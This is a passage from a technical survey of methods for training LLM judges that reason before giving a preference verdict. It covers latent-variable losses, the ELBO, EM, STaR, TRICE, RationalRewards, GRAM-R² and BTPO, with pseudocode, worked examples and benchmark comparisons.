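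It is harder to predict whether a judge's rationales would shrink. Reasoning recovered on mathematics problems, where a model has to work out the answer before writing it. Some comparisons also require this, such as checking which of two solutions is correct, but in others the judge may do nearly as well from a first impression. A rationale also tends to commit the judge to one verdict, and the per-rationale log loss penalises confident mistakes severely, so a judge could lower that loss by writing less and staying unsure. The marginal loss should create less of this pressure, although an estimate from only a few rationales retains some of it. A developer who uses either loss should track rationale length during training.

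### One training step

The following pseudocode performs one training step for a pairwise judge under the marginal loss, with self-normalised weights. A judge that scores each response separately needs a different estimate, because every comparison then involves two rationales.

```
K = 8

for each comparison (x, y*) in the batch:
    put the two responses in random order and adjust y* to match

    # Write rationales and read the labelled verdict's probability
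    for k = 1 to K:
        z[k] = rationale sampled from p(z | x) at temperature 1
        l[k] = log p(y* | x, z[k]), renormalised over A and B

    # Estimate the loss and compute the weights
    loss = log(K) - logsumexp(l[1], ..., l[K])
    w    = softmax(l[1], ..., l[K])      # treat w as constants

    # Add up the gradient one rationale at a time
    for k = 1 to K:
        rationale_part = (w[k] - 1/K) * log p(z[k] | x)
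        verdict_part   = w[k] * log p(y* | x, z[k])
        backpropagate  -(rationale_part + verdict_part) / batch_size

update the judge's parameters
```

`logsumexp` adds the verdict probabilities in log space, which prevents very small numbers from being rounded to zero. The variable `loss` is only for monitoring. The gradient comes from the two parts at the end, which both use the same renormalised verdict probability. Treating the weights as constants is essential, because differentiating through them would add incorrect terms to the gradient. It also saves memory, since the program can process one rationale at a time once it has computed all the weights.

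Where to end the rationale needs some care, because a tokenizer may split the same characters differently depending on what follows them. Inserting a labelled verdict after the rationale can therefore produce tokens that the judge would never have written. Zhou and colleagues end the rationale at "<answer", without the closing bracket, because the tokenizers they used have no token that spans that boundary. Training became unstable when they split the text after the full tag instead.

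For Judge 1 with three good rationales and one bad one, the code computes a loss of −log 0.74 = 0.30 and makes the good rationales more likely and the bad one less likely. If all the rationales are bad, only `verdict_part` has an effect, so a developer who wants to skip such comparisons can add the check just after computing `l`. Tang and colleagues' results also suggest multiplying `verdict_part` by a small coefficient. The update then no longer estimates the marginal loss's gradient, but it puts less pressure on the judge to learn the labels regardless of its reasoning.

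The rationales must come from the current judge. If a developer makes several updates from one batch, the later updates use rationales from an older version of the judge, and each rationale then needs a further correction for the change in its probability. The simplest approach is to discard the rationales after one update, which means generating K new ones for every comparison in the next batch.

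## Rationales written with the label in view

The methods in the previous section learn from rationales that the judge writes without seeing the label. If P is the preference probability of the labelled verdict y*, the judge must write 1/P rationales on average to reach y* once. That is two rationales at P = 0.5 and fifty at P = 0.02, where 85% of groups of eight rationales contain none that reaches y*.

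A developer can search more efficiently by showing the label to the model that writes the rationale. A model that is shown the two answers about ocean species and told that people preferred A can look for something in A's favour, and may find the limit of two species on its first attempt. Let q(z|x,y*) be the distribution of rationales from a writer that sees the label. The writer can be a larger model, usually called a teacher, or the judge itself with a hint in its prompt. The finished judge won't have the label, so the developer needs a loss that connects q's rationales to the judge's own preference probability.

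### The evidence lower bound

Multiplying and dividing each term of the preference probability by q gives

P(y*|x) = Σ_z q(z|x,y*) [p(z|x) p(y*|x,z) / q(z|x,y*)],

which is an average under q. Taking the log inside the average can only lower the result, by Jensen's inequality, so

log P(y*|x) ≥ E_{z ~ q}[log p(y*|x,z)] − KL(q(z|x,y*) ‖ p(z|x)).

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, where "evidence" means the probability of the observed data, here the label. *RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls its two parts the prediction term and the regularisation term. The prediction term is high when q's rationales lead the judge to the labelled verdict. The regularisation term is the KL divergence, which is large when q produces rationales the judge would seldom write without the label.

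Bayes' rule gives the size of the gap. Since p(z|x) p(y*|x,z) equals P(y*|x) times the rationale posterior p(z|x,y*),

log P(y*|x) = ELBO + KL(q(z|x,y*) ‖ p(z|x,y*)).

The bound is therefore exact when q is the rationale posterior. When q is the judge's own distribution p(z|x), the regularisation term is zero and the negative of the bound is the per-rationale log loss. When q always produces one supplied rationale z*, the regularisation term is −log p(z*|x) and the negative of the bound is the joint loss.

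The table shows the negative of the bound for Judge 1, which writes good rationales (verdict probability 0.98) and bad ones (0.02) equally often. Judge 1's marginal loss is 0.693.

| Share of good rationales under q | Minus the prediction term | Regularisation term | Minus the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the judge itself) | 1.966 | 0 | 1.966 |
| 0.8 | 0.799 | 0.193 | 0.991 |
| 0.98 (the rationale posterior) | 0.098 | 0.595 | 0.693 |
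| 1 (one supplied rationale) | 0.020 | 0.693 | 0.713 |

With real text the regularisation term can be far larger. If the judge's log probability for each token of a teacher's 500-token rationale is on average 0.1 lower than the teacher's, the KL divergence is 50, and the judge mostly learns the teacher's writing style, as it does under the joint loss. In principle a developer could correct for the mismatch by weighting each rationale by p(z|x) p(y*|x,z) / q(z|x,y*), but over hundreds of tokens these weights vary by so many orders of magnitude that a single rationale would usually dominate the estimate.

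### Expectation-maximisation

The bound leads to a classic algorithm for models with latent variables, expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates two steps. The expectation step sets q to the rationale posterior under the current judge, so that the bound equals log P(y*|x). The maximisation step holds q fixed and changes the judge's weights to raise the bound. With q fixed, this means maximising

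E_{z ~ q}[log p(z|x) + log p(y*|x,z)],

which is supervised fine-tuning on rationales from q. The bound touches log P(y*|x) before the maximisation step and cannot exceed it afterwards, so a round of exact EM never lowers the log probability of the labels.

Suppose training can change how often Judge 1 writes each rationale but not the verdict probabilities given each rationale. The first expectation step gives the good rationale a weight of 0.98, and the maximisation step makes the judge write it 98% of the time. This raises the preference probability of the right verdict from 0.5 to 0.961, and a second round raises it to 0.980.

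The guarantee holds only with exact samples from the posterior, or at least an exact average over it, and a language model can't directly produce either. The methods below differ mainly in what they use in place of the expectation step.

### Filtering and Markov chains, 2022–2023

The first approximations come from work on question answering that predates judges trained to reason. They are easiest to follow if the rationale determines the answer, so that p(y|x,z) is either 0 or 1, an assumption that *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) makes explicit. The posterior is then the model's own distribution over rationales, restricted to those that end in the correct answer. Sampling rationales from the model and discarding those that end in the wrong answer gives exact samples from this posterior. The assumption roughly holds for a judge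 as certain after reasoning as the one Xu measured.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) built a training loop on this kind of filtering. They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, about ten worked examples and had it write one rationale and answer per question, using greedy decoding. They kept the rationales that reached the right answer and fine-tuned the original model on them. They then repeated the process, with the fine-tuned model writing the rationales.

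Questions that the model never answers correctly add nothing to the training set, so progress eventually stops. Zelikman and colleagues therefore added a step they call rationalisation, in which they put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and had the model write a rationale for it. They then fine-tuned the model on the rationale without the hint, as if the model had written it unaided. Here q is the judge with a hint in its prompt. On CommonsenseQA, a test with five options per question, the loop reached 68.8% without rationalisation and 72.5% with it. The result with rationalisation was 12.5 points above that of the same model fine-tuned to answer directly, and close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model thirty times larger.

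Filtering also changes how much weight each question gets. With one sampled attempt per question, a question enters the training set with probability P, so the gradient of the marginal loss becomes that of the expected-error loss. Zelikman and colleagues call their loop an approximation to reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward. Phan and colleagues describe it as a biased form of EM that gives too little weight to hard questions when the hint fails to produce a usable rationale.

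Their own method, TRICE, keeps hard questions in training by storing one rationale for each. The first stored rationale comes from a prompt that may include the answer. At each step, the current model writes a new rationale without seeing the answer. If the new rationale is correct, it replaces the stored one, and the model then trains on whichever correct rationale is stored. This is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, in which each sample depends on the one before and the long-run frequencies match the desired distribution.

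When verdict probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the chain accepts a new rationale z′ in place of z with probability

min{1, p(y*|x,z′) / p(y*|x,z)}.

For Judge 1, a good rationale always replaces a bad one, while a bad rationale replaces a good one only 2% of the time. Over many steps, the stored rationale is the good one 98% of the time, which matches the posterior.

On average, 1/P attempts pass between replacements, so the stored rationales for hard questions can be long out of date. If the model has changed much in the meantime, the gradient is biased. Phan and colleagues tested TRICE on grade-school mathematics problems and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. TRICE typically improved accuracy on new questions more than STaR did, and it beat fine-tuning on rationales written by people.

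These methods are less reliable for training judges, partly because a low P may mean that the preference label is wrong. Plain filtering leaves out most such comparisons, but hinting leads the model to write a rationale for the wrong label, and TRICE may train on that rationale repeatedly until the model reaches the label on its own.

The filter is also weaker when there are only two verdicts. Suppose half of a judge's rationales are sound and lead to the right verdict 90% of the time, while the other half are worthless and lead to it only by chance. Then 82% of the rationales that pass the filter are sound if there are five options, but only 64% if there are two. Zelikman and colleagues warned that binary decisions would let many poor rationales through.

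### Early judges trained on their own and borrowed rationales

In 2024 Mahan and colleagues compared filtering, hints and learning from mistakes on the same judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback, a set of 61,000 general comparisons. The filtering version, STaR-SFT, minimised the joint loss on the judge's own rationales that reached the labelled verdict. The hint version, the rationaliser, minimised the same loss on rationales from a model that had been told which response won and asked to explain why. The version that learned from mistakes, STaR-DPO, was trained on pairs of the judge's own rationales for the same comparison, one reaching the right verdict and the other the wrong one.

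They split the data into three parts and trained in three rounds, sampling from the latest judge each time. The table shows the accuracy of a majority vote over 32 rationales after the last round.

| Training | UltraFeedback | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 77.8% |
| Own correct rationales (STaR-SFT) | 67.4% | 77.1% |
| Own correct and incorrect rationales (STaR-DPO) | 73.6% | 82.6% |
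| Rationales written with the label | 73.2% | 69.5% |

The main text of the paper gives 73.9% for STaR-DPO on UltraFeedback, slightly above the appendix figure in the table. With either figure, filtering alone left the judge's score unchanged, and adding the wrong rationales raised it by about six points. Raychev and colleagues later found a similar pattern, in which STaR barely improved a judge and GRPO improved it greatly.

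Filtering did better on UltraInteract, a dataset covering mathematics, code and logic, where it raised accuracy from 68.8% to 80.1%, but STaR-DPO reached 90.2%. A correct verdict may be better evidence of sound reasoning when the comparison depends on a checkable error.

The rationaliser matched STaR-DPO on new UltraFeedback comparisons but lost about eight points on RewardBench, which contains other kinds of comparison. Its RewardBench score also fell with each round, from 75.8% to 71.9% to 69.5%. Mahan and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the rationales in training and those the judge would write itself. In the bound, this mismatch would be a large KL divergence of q from p(z|x). However, the rationaliser also trained with a learning rate twenty times that of STaR-SFT, which could by itself produce a closer fit to the training data and a larger drop in accuracy on other data.

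A second experiment varied the source of the first round's rationales and used filtering without hints. After a first round on GPT-4's rationales, the judge scored 62.9% on UltraFeedback, below its accuracy before training. Two more rounds on its own rationales raised this to 71.7%, whereas using GPT-4's rationales in every round left it at 62.6%. These results support the mismatch explanation. When the first round's rationales came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the judge scored 70.5% on UltraFeedback and 77.1% on RewardBench after that round, but two more rounds on its own rationales lowered its RewardBench score to 63.4%. Training a judge on its own text evidently doesn't guarantee that it will generalise.

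### What wrong rationales add

The theory suggests why filtering alone achieved so little. If the rationale determines the verdict, the KL divergence from the posterior to the judge's own distribution is −log P. At P = 0.68 that is 0.39 nats, spread over a rationale of several hundred tokens. The filtered rationales are therefore almost the same as those the judge already writes, and most of the words it is fine-tuned on have nothing to do with the verdict.

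A wrong rationale for the same comparison supplies a contrast. DPO, the method behind STaR-DPO, minimises

−log σ(β [log p(z⁺, y*|x) / p₀(z⁺, y*|x) − log p(z⁻, y⁻|x) / p₀(z⁻, y⁻|x)]),

where z⁺ is a rationale that ended in the right verdict, z⁻ is one that ended in the wrong verdict y⁻, p₀ is a fixed reference copy of the judge, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to a difference. Phrases that appear in both rationales largely cancel, so the update concentrates on where they differ. In the ocean example, both rationales might restate the question and list the animals, but only one mentions the limit of two.

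This loss is no longer a bound on the marginal loss. It depends only on the difference between two log ratios, so training can lower it while making the right rationale less likely than it was before training, as long as the wrong rationale's probability falls by a larger factor.

Phan and colleagues use wrong rationales by subtracting β times the gradient of the new rationale's log probability, where β is now the model's average accuracy, estimated from the other questions in the batch. Like the baselines in the previous section, this reduces noise without changing the objective. As the model improves, it learns mainly from its rare mistakes. At an accuracy of 0.9, a correct new rationale gets a weight of 0.1, while an incorrect one gets −0.9 and the stored correct rationale gets 1.

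Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, also trained a judge with DPO on contrasting rationales. They prompted a model to generate pairs of judgments with opposite preferences instead of relying on chance to produce both. Their judge outperformed a conventional reward model trained on the same preference data and was less sensitive to biases in it. Neither they nor Mahan and colleagues tested whether the rejected rationales were badly reasoned. If 30% of annotators preferred B, training will suppress some sensible arguments for B.

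### RationalRewards

*RationalRewards*, from April 2026, applies the bound directly to a judge of generated images. The input x contains a user's request and two images, plus the original image if the task was to edit one. The teacher is a 32-billion-parameter model from the Qwen3-VL family, which accepts images as well as text, and the judge starts from the 8-billion-parameter model of the same family. The preference data consist of 30,000 comparisons of edited images and 50,000 of images generated from text.

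Training has three phases. The first constructs q by prompting the teacher with the images, a scoring guide and a line stating the human preference. For each of up to four aspects, such as how well an image follows the request, the teacher writes a justification, scores each image from 1 to 4 and names a winner. It ends with a summary.

The second phase is meant to raise the prediction term. The developers show the teacher the finished rationale without the label and ask which image the rationale favours. They keep the rationale only if the answer matches the human preference, which happens about 72% of the time. Wang, Wei and colleagues report that some rejected rationales describe things absent from the images, some argue for the image people liked less, and some are too vague to favour either.

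In the third phase, the smaller model learns to produce the surviving rationales and verdicts from x alone. Because q is now fixed, minimising the KL divergence from q to p(z|x) is the same as fine-tuning on q's rationales. The teacher also scores each image separately, with the pairwise rationale as a reference, and the judge trains on these single-image rationales too.

This is roughly one round of EM, with a teacher's text replacing the expectation step. The correspondence is loose because the prediction term in the bound uses the verdict probabilities of the judge being trained, while the filter relies on the teacher. The procedure does nothing to move q closer to the judge's own rationale posterior, so the gap in the bound could be any size.

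The table compares the trained judge with its starting model, its teacher, and a version trained on the same amount of the teacher's output but without the label-aware step. MMRB2 and GenAI-Bench are collections of human preferences between images, each with one part for generation and one for editing.

| Judge | MMRB2, generation | MMRB2, editing | GenAI-Bench, generation | GenAI-Bench, editing |
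|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, 8B | 59.4 | 61.7 | 55.1 | 50.1 |
| Teacher, 32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 66.9 | 76.3 |
| Trained on the teacher's output without labels | 57.4 | 65.6 | 59.3 | 62.8 |
| RationalRewards, 8B | 64.2 | 70.3 | 69.8 | 80.1 |

The judge, RationalRewards, matches or beats a teacher four times its size. It also provided better rewards. The image generator FLUX.1-dev scored 61.0 on a prompt-following benchmark before reinforcement learning, 66.5 after training with the teacher as judge, and 70.3 after training with RationalRewards.

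Wang, Wei and colleagues attribute the advantage over plain distillation, of up to 17.3 points, to the label-aware procedure. But the distilled version seems not to have used the human labels, so the comparison combines the value of having 80,000 labels with the value of showing them to the teacher. A fairer control would have the teacher write rationales without seeing the label and keep those that reach it. The labels would then act only as a filter, as in STaR, and any remaining difference would come from showing them to the teacher.

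### How GRAM-R² chooses a justification

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, train a separate model for q instead of prompting a general one. Their preference-proving model, which has 14 billion parameters, learns from 40,500 comparisons in the HelpSteer3 data that come with written human feedback. It reads the prompt, both responses and the label, and writes a justification. For each comparison the developers sample several justifications and select the one with the highest score

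−log π(z|x,y*) / log π(z),

where π is the preference-proving model and π(z) is the probability it gives to the same text with no context. Both logs are negative, so the score is at most zero. It favours text that is likely given the comparison but unlikely on its own. Suppose one justification has a log probability of −100 in context and −200 in isolation, and a vaguer one has −80 and −90. Their scores are −0.50 and −0.89, so the rule picks the first although the second is more likely in context.

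The rule penalises stock phrases, but it is a poor test of whether the justification supports the label. By Bayes' rule,

log p(z|x,y*) − log p(z|x) = log p(y*|x,z) − log P(y*|x),

so comparing a rationale's probability with and without the label, while keeping the responses in view, would measure how much the rationale raises the probability of that label. The rule in *GRAM-R²* removes the responses together with the label. A justification full of specific details from both responses can therefore score well even if the details favour neither.

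The developers used this preference-proving model to write rationales for a million labelled comparisons, then trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on them. They then ran three rounds of self-training, each on 500,000 unlabelled examples. In each round, the judge chose a winner, the preference-proving model justified that choice, and the judge trained on the result. To limit errors, the developers took a majority vote over several predictions and discarded those with low confidence. Finally, they fine-tuned the judge on the human feedback from HelpSteer3.

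The judge scored 85.7% on RM-Bench and 81.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 79.2% and 76.9% for a generative judge trained on the same labelled preferences. These gains reflect the whole pipeline, including the unlabelled data, so they don't show how much the selection rule contributed. Voting over 16 samples added only 0.4 and 0.6 points to the judge's scores, which suggests that its verdict seldom depends on which rationale it writes.

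### Can the writer justify any label?

The main objection to all label-aware methods is that a capable model can defend whichever response it is told to defend. If the label in the ocean example were B, the teacher could praise B's fuller list, as the untrained judge did without being told to. A fluent justification is therefore no evidence that the label is right, or that people chose that response for the stated reason.

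Consistency filters solve only part of this problem. The filter in *RationalRewards* removes rationales that fail to argue for the label, but a persuasive argument for a wrong label still passes. Although the filter's formula conditions on the images, the prompt that implements it contains only the user's request and the rationale. The teacher can't look at the images again, so a defect it invented in the losing image would help the rationale pass. The rationale also includes scores and a winner for each aspect, so the teacher may need to do little more than read them to recover the verdict. Wang, Wei and colleagues define a valid rationale as one with enough information to predict the preference, and the filter does test for that. Running the filter on rationales written for deliberately reversed labels would show how much else it tests. If close to 72% of those also survived, the filter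 would be measuring whether a rationale supports the label the teacher was given, regardless of whether that label is correct.

The regularisation term would discourage contrived rationales if the developer used it to choose among q's outputs. Suppose the judge, working without the label, would write a sound rationale 30% of the time and a contrived one 0.1% of the time. The contrived one then adds 5.7 more to the loss than the sound one. In *RationalRewards* and *GRAM-R²*, however, q's rationales are fixed by the time the judge trains on them, and training reduces the KL divergence by making the judge write more like q. The judge therefore becomes more likely to write any contrived rationale that survives the filter. Even if the developer used the term for selection, it would only measure how likely the judge is to write a rationale, and a judge biased towards long answers readily writes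 that the longer one is more thorough.

Removing the label before distillation has a more useful effect, because the judge must then predict the rationale from x alone. It can learn to argue for A only to the extent that the input indicates that people prefer A. If the labels were random, it would learn to argue for each response half the time. This protects the accuracy of the verdict, which may be why the judges in both papers do well on benchmarks despite the objection.

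Showing the writer the label doesn't give the judge the right reasons, because a writer that knows the winner may favour it from the first sentence. A judge that imitates this text has to commit to a side before it has compared anything, and the rest of its rationale elaborates on a guess. *RationalRewards* adds to the problem in its single-image step by instructing the teacher to hide its reference comment and write as if it had reached the assessment independently, so the judge learns to imitate an analysis that did not produce the scores.

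Developers can check for early commitment by cutting rationales off at various points and measuring the verdict probability at each. If the probability is near 0 or 1 after the first sentence, the remaining text has little influence on the decision. Developers could also have the teacher write several rationales for each label, and keep a comparison only when the judge, without seeing the label, assigns higher probability to the rationales for the human label. That would use the regularisation term to select rationales, but it would discard the comparisons that the judge gets wrong, which were the reason for showing the label.

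## A separate rationale for each response

The loss functions so far suit a pairwise judge, which writes one rationale per comparison, but a pointwise judge writes one for each response. Feng and colleagues derive a training method for this case, Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization (BTPO), which they first released in October 2025 as Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning.

The developer shows the judge a prompt and a response and asks it to evaluate, for example, how helpful the response is. After the judge writes its rationale, the developer asks whether the response is good, yes or no. The developer reads the probability of "Yes" from the model without generating an answer, so the judge cannot fail by writing a verdict in the wrong format. The same pass through the model gives the probability of the rationale, which is also needed for training.

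Let p₊ be the probability of "Yes" for the preferred response, averaged over all the rationales the judge might write about it, and let p₋ be the same average for the other response. The preference probability of the labelled verdict is

P = p₊ / (p₊ + p₋).

This is the Bradley-Terry model with log p as the score. Only the ratio matters, so a judge with averages of 0.8 and 0.4 has the same P as one with 0.08 and 0.04. A probability can't exceed 1, so a high P requires a low p₋ (at most 0.11 for P to reach 0.9). Training therefore pushes the judge towards "No" for the response people liked less even when both are good, so "Yes" may come to mean "likely to win" more than "good".

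The formula also describes a procedure that picks one of the two responses at random and has the judge write a rationale and an answer for it. If the answer is "Yes", that response wins; otherwise the procedure starts again. In each round, the preferred response wins with probability ½p₊ and the other with probability ½p₋, so the preferred response wins overall with probability P.

### Two logs with opposite signs

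The marginal loss is

−log P = −log p₊ + log(p₊ + p₋).

Both logs contain averages over rationales. For a pairwise judge, taking the log before averaging gives an upper bound on the marginal loss, by Jensen's inequality. Here the same step makes −log p₊ too high and log(p₊ + p₋) too low, so their sum can be above or below the marginal loss.

Suppose the judge gives one response a "Yes" probability of 0.5 after every rationale, and gives the other 0.9 after half of its rationales and 0.1 after the rest. Both average 0.5, so P is 0.5 and the marginal loss is 0.693, whichever response people preferred. Computing the log loss for each pair of rationales and then averaging gives 0.606 if people preferred the steady response and 1.117 if they preferred the variable one. Because this average can be below the marginal loss, lowering it guarantees nothing about the marginal loss.

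A different inequality does give a bound. Since log t ≤ t − 1 for any positive t, setting t = (p₊ + p₋)/c gives

log(p₊ + p₋) ≤ (p₊ + p₋)/c + log c − 1

for any positive number c, with equality when c = p₊ + p₋. The right-hand side has no log around an average, so a developer can estimate it from samples without bias, then apply Jensen's inequality to −log p₊ alone. Feng and colleagues don't use a bound and estimate the gradient of the marginal loss directly.

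### The gradient and its two weights

Differentiating the loss gives

∇ loss = −∇ log p₊ + (∇p₊ + ∇p₋) / (p₊ + p₋).

Replacing each ∇p with p ∇ log p and collecting terms gives

∇ loss = −[p₋ / (p₊ + p₋)] (∇ log p₊ − ∇ log p₋).

Feng and colleagues call the factor in square brackets the misalignment weight. It is the probability that the judge assigns to the wrong response, 1 − P, and it has the same role in the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

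Now suppose the judge writes K rationales about each response. Let a_1, …, a_K be the "Yes" probabilities after those about the preferred response, and b_1, …, b_K after those about the other. The estimated misalignment weight is

m = Σ_k b_k / (Σ_k a_k + Σ_k b_k).

The paper's equation for this estimate has the preferred response's probabilities in the numerator, which would give P instead of 1 − P. Training would then give almost no weight to a comparison at P = 0.01 and almost full weight to one at P = 0.99. The numerator is almost certainly a misprint, because it contradicts the previous equation and the accompanying text, where the weight is large when the judge disagrees with the label.

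The gradients of log p₊ and log p₋ each have the form already derived for the pairwise judge, with self-normalised weights within each response's group of rationales:

∇ log p₊ ≈ Σ_k u_k [∇ log p(Yes|x₊,z_k) + ∇ log p(z_k|x₊)], where u_k = a_k / Σ_j a_j.

Here x₊ is the prompt with the preferred response. The estimate for the other response uses weights v_k = b_k / Σ_j b_j and enters the loss with the opposite sign. Training therefore makes the judge more likely to write favourable rationales about the preferred response and less likely to write them about the other.

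BTPO applies this gradient in two steps. It first updates the "Yes" probabilities, then recomputes both weights with the updated judge before training the rationales. In the second step, the advantage of a rationale about the preferred response is u_k − 1/K. The sign has to change for a rationale about the other response, although the paper's training objective doesn't show this.

The rationale step uses GRPO's limit on the size of an update, and it averages over the tokens of each rationale and over the rationales in the group. With four rationales of 500 tokens each, this averaging makes the rationale part of the gradient 2,000 times smaller than the derivation requires. Averaging over tokens also gives each token of a short rationale more weight than each token of a long one. As implemented, BTPO therefore only loosely follows the gradient of the marginal loss.

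### A worked example

Suppose the judge writes two rationales about each response.

| | "Yes" probabilities | Average | Rationale weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.643 and 0.357 |
| Other response | 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.75 and 0.25 |

The estimated preference probability is 0.7/1.1 = 0.636, so the loss is 0.452 and the misalignment weight is 0.364. The push on each rationale is its weight minus one half, multiplied by 0.364. This gives +0.052 and −0.052 for the rationales about the preferred response, and −0.091 and +0.091 for those about the other. The judge mainly learns to stop writing the rationale that overrated the other response.

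The verdict part is also uneven across the two responses. The derivative of log p with respect to the log-odds of "Yes" is 1 − p, which is larger for the response with the lower probability. Summed over both rationales, the push towards "Yes" for the preferred response is 0.088, and the push towards "No" for the other is 0.182. So when the judge already ranks the two responses correctly, it learns to reject the other response faster than it learns to approve the preferred one.

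### Averaging the ratio instead

Another model compares the responses after each pair of rationales and averages the results:

P′ = E[a / (a + b)],

where a and b are the "Yes" probabilities after one independently written rationale about each response. In the example, the four possible pairs give 0.600, 0.818, 0.455 and 0.714, so P′ is 0.647. BTPO's ratio of averages was 0.636.

P′ treats the pair of rationales as a single latent variable, so everything derived for the pairwise judge applies, including Jensen's inequality. The log loss averaged over the four pairs, 0.459, is therefore an upper bound on −log P′, which is 0.436. The average log loss is also higher than BTPO's loss of 0.452 here, but the steady and variable responses show that it isn't always higher.

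In the worked example, the choice between the two models hardly affects training. Under the average of ratios, the pushes are +0.048 and −0.048 for the rationales about the preferred response, and −0.092 and +0.092 for those about the other. The two models differ more when a response's score varies a lot from one rationale to another. The steady response above, which always scores 0.5, ties with the variable one under the ratio of averages but beats it with probability 0.595 under the average of ratios.

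The average of ratios also doesn't preserve the Bradley-Terry property that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If a third response always gets a "Yes" probability of 0.1, the average of ratios gives the steady response odds of 1.47 to 1 over the variable one, and the variable one odds of 2.33 to 1 over the third. Multiplying these gives 3.43 to 1, but the steady response's odds over the third are 5 to 1. With the ratio of averages, each response has one score, so the odds always multiply.

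Each model matches a way of using the judge. The ratio of averages applies when a developer averages each response's "Yes" probability over several runs and then compares the averages. The average of ratios applies when the judge rates each response once and chooses between them in proportion to the two ratings.

### An average of ratios that collapsed

*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) starts from the average of ratios. Its judge writes a critique of one response and then a numerical score s as text. The preference probability is the average of σ(s₊ − s₋) over pairs of sampled scores. This is the formula for P′ with e^s in place of the "Yes" probability.

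The method samples four critiques per response and scores the response from each one. In the version closest to the theory, the reward for a critique of the preferred response is σ(s₊ − s₋) averaged over the four scores sampled for the rejected response. The reward for a critique of the rejected response is the same quantity averaged over the preferred response's four scores. GRPO then turns the rewards into advantages within each response's group. Together the rewards estimate P′ rather than its log, so this is an expected-error loss.

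Training collapsed when they tried this on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the scores sampled for a single response spread further and further apart. Four cruder rewards based on the same comparisons all improved the model. The best gave a critique +1 if its score fell on the correct side of the other group's mean score, and −1 otherwise.

Song and colleagues offer two reasons for the collapse. The reward keeps rising as the gap between the responses widens, even when their order is already right, and GRPO's normalisation within the group amplifies the differences. The normalisation is probably the larger problem, because the sigmoid flattens as the gap grows, which would otherwise remove most of the incentive to widen it. Suppose the other response scores 2, and two critiques of the preferred response give it 9 and 8. Their rewards are 0.9991 and 0.9975. As *When Rewards Depend on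 the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, dividing by the standard deviation of two samples keeps only the sign of their difference, so the advantages are +1 and −1, as large as if one critique had been right and the other wrong. With the cruder reward, both critiques earn +1, so both advantages are zero and there is no incentive to widen the gap further.

A run without the division would test this explanation. The variant Dr. GRPO leaves it out and, according to the derivation in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), increases the raw success rate. Leaving it out may matter little when rewards are right-or-wrong. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics for 80 steps, and Dr. GRPO finished 0.3 and 1.8 points above the standard method in two runs, which is about as much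 as results vary between runs. However, right-or-wrong rewards cannot show the problem described here, because they never differ by only 0.0016.

BTPO avoids the division, so its rationale advantages shrink when the rationales have similar "Yes" probabilities. The misalignment weight shrinks them further once the judge orders the responses correctly. Standardising the advantages after applying this weight would cancel it, because every rationale in a group shares the same weight.

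### BTPO against its baselines

Feng and colleagues trained four instruction-tuned models on three sets of comparisons, using four rationales per response, each of at most 1,000 tokens. They did no supervised fine-tuning on rationales. The first set, on helpfulness and harmlessness, has 20,000 comparisons sampled from an existing collection of conversations. For the second, on instruction following, human experts compared 14,407 pairs of answers written by Llama 4. In one pair, the user eats vegan food plus shellfish and wants no vegan substitutes, and the rejected answer suggests shrimp in garlic butter. The third set has 16,252 pairs of solutions to mathematics problems. In one pair, the preferred solution correctly simplifies √242 to 11√2, while the other gives 22. In its rationale for each of these two solutions, a trained judge worked the problem out again before accepting or rejecting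 the answer.

The four baselines include a conventional Bradley-Terry reward model and GRAM, a pairwise judge that answers without a rationale. The other two write rationales and are trained with GRPO on a right-or-wrong reward. One is a pairwise judge, and the other is a pointwise judge that writes a score from 0 to 10. The table gives accuracy on held-out comparisons, in per cent.

| Dataset and base model | Bradley-Terry | GRAM | GRPO, pairwise | GRPO, pointwise | BTPO |
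|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 67.1 | 67.4 | 61.0 | 54.9 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.9 | 68.7 | 64.7 | 59.3 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.2 | 68.7 | 63.2 | 55.8 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4 | 67.1 | 65.3 | 58.7 | 72.2 |
| Instruction following | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57.0 | 53.3 | 51.1 | 50.0 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.7 | 50.2 | 52.2 | 50.0 | 60.1 |
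| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.7 | 50.4 | 50.1 | 50.0 | 61.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4 | 50.0 | 53.4 | 50.0 | 65.2 |
| Mathematics | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 76.3 | 74.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.5 | 81.0 | 53.7 | 52.4 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.2 | 72.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 81.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.4 | 71.9 | 50.2 | 58.4 | 84.2 |

BTPO beats the Bradley-Terry model in all twelve settings. The average gain is 2.5 points on helpfulness and harmlessness, 1.9 on instruction following and 5.1 on mathematics. With about 800 test comparisons and an accuracy near 60%, the standard error is about 1.7 points, so any single gain on instruction following is weak evidence. The consistent gains across four base models are better evidence, although all four were tested on the same items.

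Feng and colleagues also trained a Bradley-Terry model on Llama 3.2 3B using responses with rationales from the untrained Llama model, to see whether any rationale would help as much as one from a trained model. In a second test on Llama 3.2 3B, they trained BTPO without the misalignment weight.

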